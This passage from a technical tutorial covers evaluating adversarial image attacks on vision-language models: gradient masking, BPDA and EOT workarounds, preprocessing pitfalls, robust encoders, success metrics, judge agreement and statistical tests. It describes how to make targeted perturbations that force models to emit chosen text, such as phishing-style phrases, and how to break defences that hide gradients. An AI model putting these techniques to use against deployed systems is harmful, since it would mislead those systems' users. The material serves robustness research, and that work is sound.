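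A low success rate can mean that few adversarial images exist within the perturbation budget, or that many exist and the attack missed them. An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable by finding one adversarial image, but it cannot prove robustness by failing, so a model's score under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares the problem to proving a theorem, where a wrong proof is much easier to write than a correct one.

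### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can cause an attack to miss adversarial images by making the gradients useless, even though the images still exist. Suppose a model's preprocessing rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 4 levels. Tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and BIM never changes the image. But a change of 4 levels survives the rounding, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still shift the rounded pixel values by up to two steps.

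*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect. Some contained steps with no useful derivative or with numerical errors. Others behaved randomly, so a single gradient was a poor estimate of the average. Still others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

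Two of their remedies also work on VLMs. If a step g has no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. When g(x) is close to x, the substitute can be the identity:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the rounding example, BPDA gives BIM a nonzero gradient, so the pixels move until they cross a rounding threshold. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles a random step t by averaging the gradient of f(t(x)) over several draws of t.

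### The checks

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer checklist. Several checks rest on the same argument. A white-box attacker may choose any image within the budget, so if a weaker method finds an adversarial image within that budget where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed it.

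| Check | Expected result | Likely causes of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss at each step | It mostly improves, then levels off | Zero gradient, wrong sign, steps too large |
| Double the number of steps | White-box success neither falls nor rises much | Bouncing, or a run that was too short |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do at least as well | Masked gradients, poor settings |
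| Raise the budget | Success never falls and finally approaches 100% | Faulty attack, masked gradients |
| Try images made on a similar model | They succeed less often than white-box images | Masked gradients, faulty preprocessing |
| Try random noise of the same size | It does much less | Weak attack, lenient judge |

Plotting the loss at each step takes almost no effort. If the loss is flat from the start, the gradient may be zero, as it is when the loss measures distance from the clean image's embedding and the attack starts at the clean image. If the loss improves steadily but the answers don't change, the optimisation is working and the loss may be a poor measure of what the attacker wants.

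Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on image classifiers at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack had not converged after 1,000 steps: running it five times as long raised the success rate from 69% to 83%. More steps should never weaken a white-box attack that keeps its best image, though they can reduce transfer to other models.

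The budget check works because a large enough budget makes the task trivial. With ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and no model can describe the originals from that. With no limit at all, a targeted attack that aims at another picture can simply replace the image with the target. Removing the limit would be a useful test of Zini and colleagues' 2% success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision. If the rate stayed near 2%, the fault would lie in the attack or the judge. If it rose, the optimisation would work in principle, though it might still fail at small budgets. When the target is an arbitrary sentence, there may be no image that makes the model write it exactly, so even a working attack may not reach 100%.

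Transfer and white-box attacks need to be compared image by image. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and a transfer attack on 40. The white-box attack has the higher average, as expected, but if 15 of the transfer attack's 40 successes are on images where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed at least 15 adversarial images. In Paredes La Torre's study of shopping agents, even the average success rate was higher for an attack made on a surrogate than for the white-box attacks.

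Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. On a VLM, every point needs a newly generated answer, so this is practical for only a few images. A handful of random draws per image can instead measure how often the success criterion counts a harmless rewording as a success. If an attack succeeds no more often than these random draws, its success rate is not evidence that it works.

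A model can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a conclusive test, although the signs do not cover every case of obfuscated gradients. They focus on defences that inject random noise.

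An evaluator can therefore test the attack as well as the model by running the same code on a model known to be vulnerable, such as the same VLM with its ordinary encoder. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* also proposes an active test to complement the search for warning signs. The most demanding approach is to design an attack for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen peer-reviewed defences, after searching each paper and its code for weaknesses the original evaluation might have missed.

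### Faults between the pixels and the answer

In a VLM, an attack can also fail because the code that computes the gradient processes the image differently from the code that produces the answer. The evaluator can locate the fault by computing the loss on the same adversarial image at four stages: inside the attack, after rounding pixel values to whole numbers, after saving and reloading, and after the model's preprocessing. A sudden change in the loss from one stage to the next shows where the perturbation was lost.

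Resizing often removes the adversarial perturbation. Many attacks perturb a small image that has already been resized. The evaluator then enlarges and saves it, and the model resizes it again. If two neighbouring pixels were changed by +8 and −8 levels and the resizing averages them, the changes cancel. Even a slight resize can do this, such as the one from 1,000 to 1,008 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL, whose preprocessing rounds each side to a multiple of 28. To prevent this, the evaluator can perturb the image at its original size and include the resizing in the gradient computation. For a quick test, the evaluator can start from images whose dimensions the model leaves unchanged.

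If the attack code squeezes the whole image into a square but the model crops to the centre, the perturbation falls on different patches from those it was made for. Running a clean image through both versions of the preprocessing reveals the mismatch, because the outputs should be identical apart from rounding.

Some VLMs cut a large image into tiles and encode them alongside a reduced overview. If the attack uses only the overview, the language model may still get correct information from the tiles. The attack's loss then improves while the full model's loss hardly changes, and the attack's version of the model produces a different number of image vectors from the full model. To correct this, the code should build the overview and all the tiles from one perturbed image, so that backpropagation sums their gradients. If a preprocessing library converts the image to whole numbers, the gradient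 stops there, and the attacker can use BPDA.

Low precision can erase gradients as well as steps. For a choice between two answers, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the slope of the log-odds times the probability of the wrong answer. If that probability is 0.00001 and the slope is 0.001, the gradient is 10⁻⁸. The 16-bit format float16 has no positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it stores zero, and the sign step doesn't move the pixel. The symptom is a large share of gradients that are exactly zero. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before backpropagation helps and doesn't change the signs. Rerunning the failed attacks in 32-bit precision is slower but also reduces rounding errors in the rest of the model.

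Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds every value to a whole level. This matters most at small budgets, because at 1/255 each value can change by at most one level. Some code drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. If a pixel starts at 100 and the attack raises it to 101, the computer may hold the new value as 100.99999 and save it as 100, which erases the change. The evaluator should round to the nearest level, check the budget again and measure success on the reloaded file. Starting the attack from the clean image and using whole levels for the budget and step size avoids most of the problem, and BPDA can handle rounding inside the attack.

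JPEG compression removes more. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as 64 frequencies and rounds their strengths, usually more coarsely for fine detail. Changing every pixel in a block by 2 levels can alter the strength of any one frequency by at most 16. If JPEG rounds that strength to multiples of 40 and the clean value is zero, the change disappears. An attack that works from a lossless PNG file but fails from a JPEG has lost its effect to this compression. PNG is the right choice for testing the model alone. If the system under test compresses its inputs, the attack should include that compression and use BPDA for the backward pass. JPEG can also push pixels outside the budget, so the evaluator should state whether ε applies before or after compression.

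Sampling the model's answers can make a successful attack look like a failure, or the reverse. If the model gives the attacker's chosen answer with a probability of 0.4, a single sample succeeds 40% of the time, but at least one of five samples succeeds 92% of the time. A sign of this problem is that the same file gets different answers on repeated runs. Always choosing the most likely token removes this variation. If the system normally samples, the evaluator should draw the same number of answers for every image, clean and attacked. Sampling does not mask the gradient, because it happens after the model has computed the logits. Random changes to the image do affect the gradient, so the attack needs EOT. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing such randomness at one value. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the reason.

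### From OpenFlamingo to adversarially trained encoders

Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 study became a template for later evaluations. They attacked the 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo in single precision, with 1,000 examples per dataset. They ran APGD for 500 steps, the most their resources allowed, and started with a step size of ε instead of 2ε because this made the attack stronger.

The untargeted attack lowered the caption score on COCO from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein also shuffled human captions among the pictures and got an average score of 3.0, so at 4/255 the model's captions scored no better than human captions written for other pictures. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255 and 1.1% at 4/255.

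The success of the targeted attacks depended on the target sentence. "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of outputs at 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255. A longer sentence, a false report about vaccine side effects, appeared in 4.0% of outputs at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. The 4.0% is weak evidence of robustness, because Schlarmann and Hein found that the attack improved when they raised the number of steps from 500 to 5,000.

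Later researchers tried to make the vision encoder robust. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on adversarial images while preserving its original embeddings as far as possible, so that it can replace the ordinary encoder in an existing VLM. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan compared eight encoders, seven of them adversarially trained. They connected each to the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B and tested it on 500 random images per dataset.

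The evaluation used two untargeted attacks. The simpler one ran 100 steps of APGD at half precision, with a single human caption or answer as the label. The other, APGD-Ensemble, first attacked several correct captions or answers at half precision. It then took the images whose scores were still above a threshold and attacked them again in single precision.

The table gives caption scores averaged over the COCO and Flickr30k photo datasets, and accuracy on OK-VQA. The "Ens." column uses APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, and the other attack columns use single APGD.

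| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Ens. | OK-VQA: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Ens. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 56.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 22.9 | 8.1 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 53.0 | 30.9 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
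| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| AdvXL-H | web images and texts, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 51.2 | 39.4 | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| AdvXL-G | web images and texts, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 52.0 | 39.9 | 31.5 | 25.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images and texts | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web images and texts | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 26.9 |

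Encoders trained on adversarial web images paired with their texts kept far more of their scores than the others, but scores also depended heavily on the attack. At the same budget of 8/255, FARE⁴'s caption score was 39.0 under single APGD and 13.0 under the ensemble. On OK-VQA, FARE⁴, Sim-CLIP⁴ and ViT-B/16 were within a point of one another under single APGD, but Sim-CLIP⁴ led by more than four points under the ensemble. The ensemble differs from single APGD in its labels, its precision and its second attempt, and these results do not show which difference made it stronger.

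The single attack also failed the budget check on ordinary CLIP, a model with almost no robustness. On the general questions of VQAv2, accuracy was 28.4% at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255. The ensemble lowered it to zero, so the nearly flat curve under the single attack was not evidence of robustness. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, accuracy under single APGD rose slightly with the budget, from 6.2% to 6.5%. A likely reason is that questions often have several acceptable answers, and when an attack targets only one of them, the model can still give another.

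Malik and colleagues also report a transfer test on four of the encoders, in versions of LLaVA that they had fine-tuned more fully. White-box attacks did more damage in every case. At 8/255, the COCO caption scores were:

| Encoder in the victim | White-box attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0 | 44.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 19.1 | 96.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 44.1 | 93.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 46.6 | 95.1 |

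This makes severe gradient masking less likely, but the robust encoders' remaining scores are still upper limits. On OpenFlamingo, 100 steps of APGD at 1/255 lowered the caption score to 19.4, and 5,000 steps lowered it to 7.5. Malik and colleagues ran an attack to produce chosen captions, using 10,000 steps on 25 images with three captions each. It succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and mostly succeeded on FARE⁴ at 8/255, but it largely failed on AdvXLCLIP-L.

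### Training on PGD images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD to raise the loss and then updates the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The aim is

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

With three PGD steps, each update takes about four gradient computations instead of one.

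In the earlier linear example with 150,528 pixel values, an attack at 8/255 shifts the output by 4.7 when the average slope is 0.001. To limit that shift to 1, the training would have to reduce the average slope to about 0.0002. The model then relies less on weak evidence spread over many pixels, even where that evidence is useful on clean images.

The encoders varied widely in how much clean accuracy they lost. Compared with ordinary CLIP, FARE⁴ lost about 13 points on clean captions, ViT-B/16 lost 46 and AdvXLCLIP-H lost almost nothing. Text reading was affected more, with clean accuracy on TextVQA falling from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE⁴ and 22.6% with AdvXL-G, although AdvXLCLIP-H kept 42.3%. AdvXLCLIP-L, the fairest comparison because it is the same size as CLIP, lost about four points on both captions and TextVQA.

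Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself, with three PGD steps at 4/255. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the projector and the language model. Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, this training raised the average caption score under the ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the clean score from 96.1 to 92.1. Averaged over four question sets, accuracy under the ensemble rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Training the encoder as well lowered the caption score under the ensemble to 35.1.

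The same procedure failed with ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under the ensemble stayed near zero. Small perturbations could completely change the CLIP encoder's output, and three steps of PGD could not make a VLM built on it robust.

More PGD steps in training did not clearly help. Under the ensemble, the caption score was 42.1 after training with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five. Differences of about a point on 500 images per dataset are too small to show that three steps are best.

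### Why PGD cannot be the only test

A model can lower its adversarial training loss without becoming robust. If its gradients point in unhelpful directions, three steps of PGD will produce weak adversarial images, and the loss on them will be low. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness for this reason. PGD training does not always have this effect, however. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier, which kept an accuracy of 47% when they attacked it on small colour images at 8/255.

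Carlini and colleagues point out that adding BIM to the test does little to address the problem. Masked gradients can also defeat MI-FGSM, so if PGD, BIM and MI-FGSM all fail on a PGD-trained model, they may be failing for the same reason.

A better test changes the loss or avoids using the model's gradients. Malik and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which optimises a different objective, and a variant of it. The results for their adversarially trained LLaVA were consistent with those from APGD. Gradient-free attacks estimate slopes by comparing the loss at nearby images, and some need only the model's final answer. They can work where the derivative is zero, but Carlini and colleagues note that they may need more than 100,000 queries per image. At a tenth of a second per query, 100,000 queries take nearly three hours, so these attacks are practical on a VLM only for a small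 sample of images.

Defences applied only at inference need to be tested with attacks built for them. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before passing it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and LLaVA's scores under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with the robust encoders. The improvement survived an ensemble attack that used EOT to average over the noise, but they report that it did not survive fully adaptive white-box attacks. They therefore recommend noise only against attackers who do not know what happens to the image at inference. Carlini and colleagues reject that assumption for security evaluations. They argue that the attacker should be assumed to know that the defence adds noise and how, but need not know the particular random draw.

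## Counting successes and comparing two attacks fairly

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that meet a stated criterion:

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here sᵢ is 1 if trial i meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For an image classifier, the criterion is a wrong label, or the label the attacker chose. A VLM writes free text, so the evaluator has to decide which answers count as successes, and this decision can matter more than the attack. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered photographs and screenshots within a budget of 16/255 to make four small open VLMs write a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". They then compared 6,615 pairs of answers, where each pair was a model's answers to the same question about the clean and the altered image.

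| Criterion | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| The new answer had any content related to the phrase | 0.756% |
| The new answer had the phrase or a close variant of its meaning | 0.287% |
| The new answer had the phrase itself, or nearly | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers out of 6,615. It is weak evidence about targeted attacks in general, because Liu and Lao passed the attack through a second network that seems to have lost the exact wording. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo directly and put one chosen sentence into every output at 4/255. The first row is also misleading because it pools the models. BLIP-2 never changed its answer, while the other three models changed theirs in at least 98.6% of pairs.

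### Scoring a single answer

With exact match, sᵢ = 1 if the answer contains the chosen string. Anyone can recompute this score without another model, but it misses paraphrases and ignores context. "This is not an ambulance" counts as a match for "ambulance", and a search for "go" also finds "goat" unless it is limited to whole words. The evaluator should also check that the answer on the clean image doesn't already contain the string.

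A language model used as a judge can recognise paraphrases. It reads the VLM's answer and the target text and returns a score J, and the trial succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ:

sᵢ = 1 if J(answerᵢ, targetᵢ) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

The result then depends on the judge, its instructions and the threshold. Xie and colleagues have the judge give 1 if the answer matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither the target nor the original description, and 0 if it still matches the original, and they define ASR as the average score. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, their attack produced the target in 14.5% of trials and fooled the model in some way in 28.4%, which gives an average of about 21%. A paper could report any of these three numbers as ASR. Their printed instructions also contain a slip, awarding 1 if the generated text resembles the "actual generated text", which must mean the target text.

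Caption similarity replaces the judge with a text encoder and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the target. Papers usually report the average, often multiplied by 100, instead of counting successes. Unrelated text can score well above zero. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, captions of clean images already scored between 40 and 48 against unrelated targets, so a score of 49 after an attack may mean very little.

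### Scores for a whole dataset

Visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks compare the model's answer with several human answers. On VQAv2, which has ten per question, the basic formula is

accuracy = min(1, number of people who gave this answer / 3)

Scoring compares the answers as strings, so "motorbike" may get no credit if every annotator wrote "motorcycle". An attack that only makes the model answer in full sentences can lower the score without making any answer wrong.

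The CIDEr caption score compares phrases of one to four words. For each length n, it turns a caption c into a vector gₙ(c) that gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. With m human captions r₁ to r_m, the score is

CIDEr = 10 × the average over n and j of cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(rⱼ))

The common version, CIDEr-D, also penalises differences in length and repeated words. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so scores can exceed 100. A correct caption in unusual words gets a low score, and a wrong one gets some credit if it shares phrases with the human captions. A fall in the average from 100 to 50 could mean that half the captions became useless or that all of them became somewhat worse.

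For CLIP-type models, the usual measure is recall at k, the share of images for which a correct caption is among the k highest-scoring candidates. The attack succeeds on an image if a correct caption is in the top k before the attack and none is afterwards. Recall depends on the number of candidates as well as on k. With ten candidates, one of them correct, and k = 5, random ranking gives a recall of 50%, but with 1,000 candidates it gives 0.5%. A caption written for another image counts as an error even if it also describes this one accurately.

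Instead of fixing the budget, an evaluator can look for the smallest one that succeeds. If εᵢ* is that budget for image i, then

ASR(ε) = share of images with εᵢ* ≤ ε

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) uses this relation to compare attacks on image classifiers across all budgets. The median of εᵢ* is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images. Unlike the mean, it stays finite when the attack fails on a few images at every budget. But two attacks can have the same median and very different success rates at 2/255. Searching for εᵢ* also takes several runs per image, and the result is only an upper limit on the true smallest budget, since a better attack might succeed with less.

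Measures can disagree about which attack is better. Xie and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on ViECap, a captioning model. MF-it matches the adversarial image with a target text, and MF-ii matches it with a target picture. MF-it had the higher caption similarity, 77.0 against 75.4, but by the judge's count it produced the target in 69.3% of trials, against 76.6% for MF-ii. One possible reason is that a measure may favour an attack whose loss resembles it. MF-it optimises a match with a CLIP text embedding, and the similarity score is also computed with CLIP text encoders.

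### Do judges agree with people?

Two judges can rank answers almost identically and still produce very different success rates. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested whether a trained network, SPARK, could supply better starting perturbations for transfer attacks. They had two language models score the same 36,000 pairs of captions from 0 to 1. The scores had a correlation of 0.937, but one judge's were 0.116 higher on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the random-start attack's average success rate across six open VLMs was 72.6% with the stricter judge and 82.4% with the more lenient one.

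This ten-point difference is larger than the improvement Shahgir and colleagues were measuring. SPARK raised the ASR by 3.7 points with the stricter judge and 2.9 with the more lenient one. On one model, Gemma 4 12B, the gains were 5.5 and 2.0 points. The average score rose by nearly the same amount with both judges, 0.029 and 0.028. With a lenient judge, there are fewer failures near the threshold that a better attack could turn into successes, so it helps to also report the average score or the ASR at several thresholds.

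Agreement between models doesn't establish agreement with people. Liu and Lao describe a check against a "human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. Studies with human raters give mixed results:

| Study | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) | Whether 300 answers were correct | 99.0% |
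| *Reading Scene States* (2026) | Whether 50 attacks had succeeded | 92% |
| *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) | Which answer 250 written explanations implied | 83.3% |
| *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) | Quality ratings of 20 items | 35–70% exact |

The tasks differ too much to rank the judges, but agreement was highest on whether an answer was right. 85–100% of the graded ratings were within one point of each other, so a judge that is unreliable about exact grades may still separate clear successes from clear failures. Some disagreements are also human errors. In the study of written explanations, the judge recovered the reference answer in 76.4% of cases, compared with 69.5% for people.

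The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Reading Scene States*, which concerns a different kind of attack, the ASR on 50 responses was 72% by the judge's labels and 80% by the majority vote of three people, or 36 successes against 40. The judge agreed with the majority on 92% of responses, which leaves four disagreements. Since the gap in successes is also four, all four disagreements must be attacks that people counted as successes and the judge did not.

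Raw agreement is also a poor guide when successes are rare. If an attack succeeds in 2% of trials, a judge that always reports failure agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater reports success. The judge that always reports failure has a κ of 0, while the judge in *Reading Scene States* has a κ of 0.78.

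Suppose a judge accepts a share h of real successes and a share f of failures. An attack with a true success rate p then has a measured rate of

h·p + f·(1 − p)

If the judge accepts 90% of real successes (h = 0.9) and 5% of failures (f = 0.05), true success rates of 60% and 50% are measured as 56% and 47.5%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. If the second attack produces vaguer captions, however, and the judge accepts 30% of its failures, its measured rate is 60% and it looks like the better attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, among attacks on language models, the one that appeared best became the weakest after correcting for false positives. People should therefore check a random sample of answers from each attack, without knowing which attack produced them.

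### Removing errors made on clean images

If a model answers 30% of questions wrongly before any attack, its error rate under an attack that does nothing is also 30%. Papers differ on whether they count the questions the model already got wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that many definitions require the model to have classified the original image correctly, while others only require its output to change.

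One remedy is to count only images that the model first answered correctly:

ASR = (right on the clean image, wrong under attack) / (right on the clean image)

The other is to report the drop from the clean score:

drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack

In an invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean images. Under attack, it still answers 200 of those 700 correctly, plus 10 that it originally got wrong. The raw error rate is 79%, the ASR is 500/700, or 71.4%, and the accuracy drop is 70 − 21 = 49 points. The 10 accidental improvements reduce the drop by one point but don't affect the ASR.

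The first method needs a yes-or-no result for each image, so using it with CIDEr requires a threshold. It also selects different images for each model. To compare models, an evaluator can use the images that all of them answered correctly, though these will tend to be the easy ones. If a model samples its answers, it will get some images right by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will fail 40% of the time on a second try with the same image, and the formula counts each of those failures as a successful attack. Always choosing the most likely token avoids this problem.

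The drop in score has a different weakness, because a low clean score has less room to fall. In Malik and colleagues' evaluation, the ensemble attack lowered the average caption score by 47.0 points with the ViT-B/16 encoder and by 55.8 points with AdvXLCLIP-H. ViT-B/16 looks more robust by this measure, but its score under attack was only 7.3, compared with 44.2 for AdvXLCLIP-H. Reporting both the clean and attacked scores prevents this misreading.

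For a targeted attack, the evaluator should remove images whose clean answer already meets the target criterion. Neither correction replaces the random-noise control.

### Equal conditions and equal cost

A comparison of BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM should vary only the starting point and the momentum, and use the same loss, budget, images, prompts, preprocessing, stopping rule and number of gradient evaluations. Small differences in software can affect the results more than the choice of algorithm does. Cinà and colleagues score an attack at 100% if it always finds the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget, one implementation of APGD scored 97% and another 39.1%. The two used different losses by default, which may explain much of the gap.

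A fair comparison must also account for when each attack stops and which image it returns. One attack may return its last image, another the image with the highest loss, and a third may stop as soon as the victim model gives a wrong answer. The third attack gets a chance to succeed at every step, and in a transfer test it also uses information from the victim. Cinà and colleagues keep the best image each attack finds, whatever the original code returns.

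The cost of a gradient attack is roughly

gradient evaluations = restarts × steps × gradients per step

Ten restarts of 20 steps take as much computation as one run of 200 steps, so comparing ten-restart PGD with a single 20-step run of BIM gives PGD ten times as much. Ten steps of VMI-FGSM with 20 neighbours take as much computation as 210 steps of MI-FGSM.

Two attacks can use the same amount of computation with different settings. One may work better with a single long run and the other with several short runs, so each should use its best settings within the same limit. The evaluator should try the same number of settings for each attack and choose among them on separate images. Otherwise, the attack with more trials has more chances to score well by luck.

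Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. In one software library, APGD used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before it could explore smaller perturbation budgets. With an ℓ₁ budget, which limits the sum of all changes, it scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. The restarts might have helped with more passes.

Step counts are an unreliable way to compare attacks, even when they are equal, because the computation per step varies. Shahgir and colleagues ran three transfer attacks for 300 steps, all with the same surrogate encoders. Two needed about 57 trillion arithmetic operations per image, while the third, MAttack-v2, needed 1,366 trillion because it processes many crops and several target images at each step. PRAFAttack, one of the two that needed less computation, had the highest success rate, at 61.6% against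 50.5% for MAttack-v2. Running time can't replace operation counts because it also depends on the software. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, two attacks that each used about 2,000 passes took 334 and 1,294 seconds.

A fair comparison also counts the compute used for training. SPARK adds almost no compute to each attack, but Shahgir and colleagues estimate that with their larger set of surrogates, it takes about 22,000 images to save as much compute as the training used.

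### Testing two attacks on the same images

Suppose an evaluator runs attacks A and B on the same 1,000 images. The figures here are invented.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 500 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 440 |

A succeeds on 54% of images and B on 52%. If these came from two separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.53 × 0.47 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.022

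and z = 0.02/0.022 ≈ 0.9. A difference of this size would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so the attacks would be indistinguishable.

But this calculation ignores the fact that both attacks faced the same images. Some images are easy for any attack and some are hard, and this variation affects A and B alike. On 940 images the attacks had the same result, which gives no reason to prefer either. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If the attacks were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to favour A as B, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. With b = 40 and c = 20,

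z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20/√60 ≈ 2.6

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The exact version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.013. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but may be too small to matter.

The overall rates aren't enough to run this test. If A alone had succeeded on 240 images and B alone on 220, the rates could still be 54% and 52%, but z would be 0.9 and the p-value about 0.35. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two percentages.

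Shahgir and colleagues used the exact McNemar test on 3,000 images for each victim. They ran 42 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about two would appear significant by chance even if SPARK had no effect. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41 and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. On InternVL3.5 with 600 steps, SPARK's advantage was 1.73 points, with a p-value of 0.044 before the correction and 0.089 after it.

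McNemar's test assumes that the trials are independent. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs come from seven original pictures, with 15 questions for each altered version, so they carry much less information than 6,615 separate photographs would. When a dataset has several questions per image, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole images with all their questions.

### Intervals for a single rate

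The textbook 95% interval for a success rate p̂ from n images is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 100 images, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate that is statistically compatible with the observed one. For 0 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. For the judge's 92% agreement on 50 responses in *Reading Scene States*, it runs from 81% to 97%, so the true agreement rate could be considerably lower than 92%.

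Computing a Wilson interval for each attack can't replace a paired test. In the invented example, A's interval is 50.9–57.1% and B's is 48.9–55.1%. The intervals overlap heavily, even though the paired test shows a difference.

The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images, so a weak attack can have a narrow interval. Schlarmann and Hein's ten-step attack failed on all 100 photographs, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 3.7%. That limit does not apply to their longest attack, which succeeded on most of the photographs.

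### What to report

Two curves are more informative than a single ASR. The first plots success against the budget, for example at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The evaluator can count a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget. If the plot shows raw errors, its value at a budget of zero is the clean error rate.

The second way to compare attacks is to plot success against gradient evaluations. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, SPARK improved PRAFAttack by 7.4 points after 300 steps but by only 3.4 after 600, while the success rate from random starts rose from 61.6% to 66.8%. The gain at a single step count is therefore a poor measure of how much a better start helps.

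With the curves, a report should give:

- the exact success criterion, including the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its agreement with people for each attack
- the clean score, the rule for excluding clean errors and the result for random noise
- the loss, budget, images, prompts, preprocessing and method of choosing tokens
- the start, step size, number of steps, decay factor, restarts and stopping rule, with the number of settings tried
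- the gradient evaluations per image, plus any training cost
- the number of independent images and a Wilson interval for each rate
- the four paired counts, the exact McNemar p-value and the number of comparisons made

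## Results when the attacker has the model's weights

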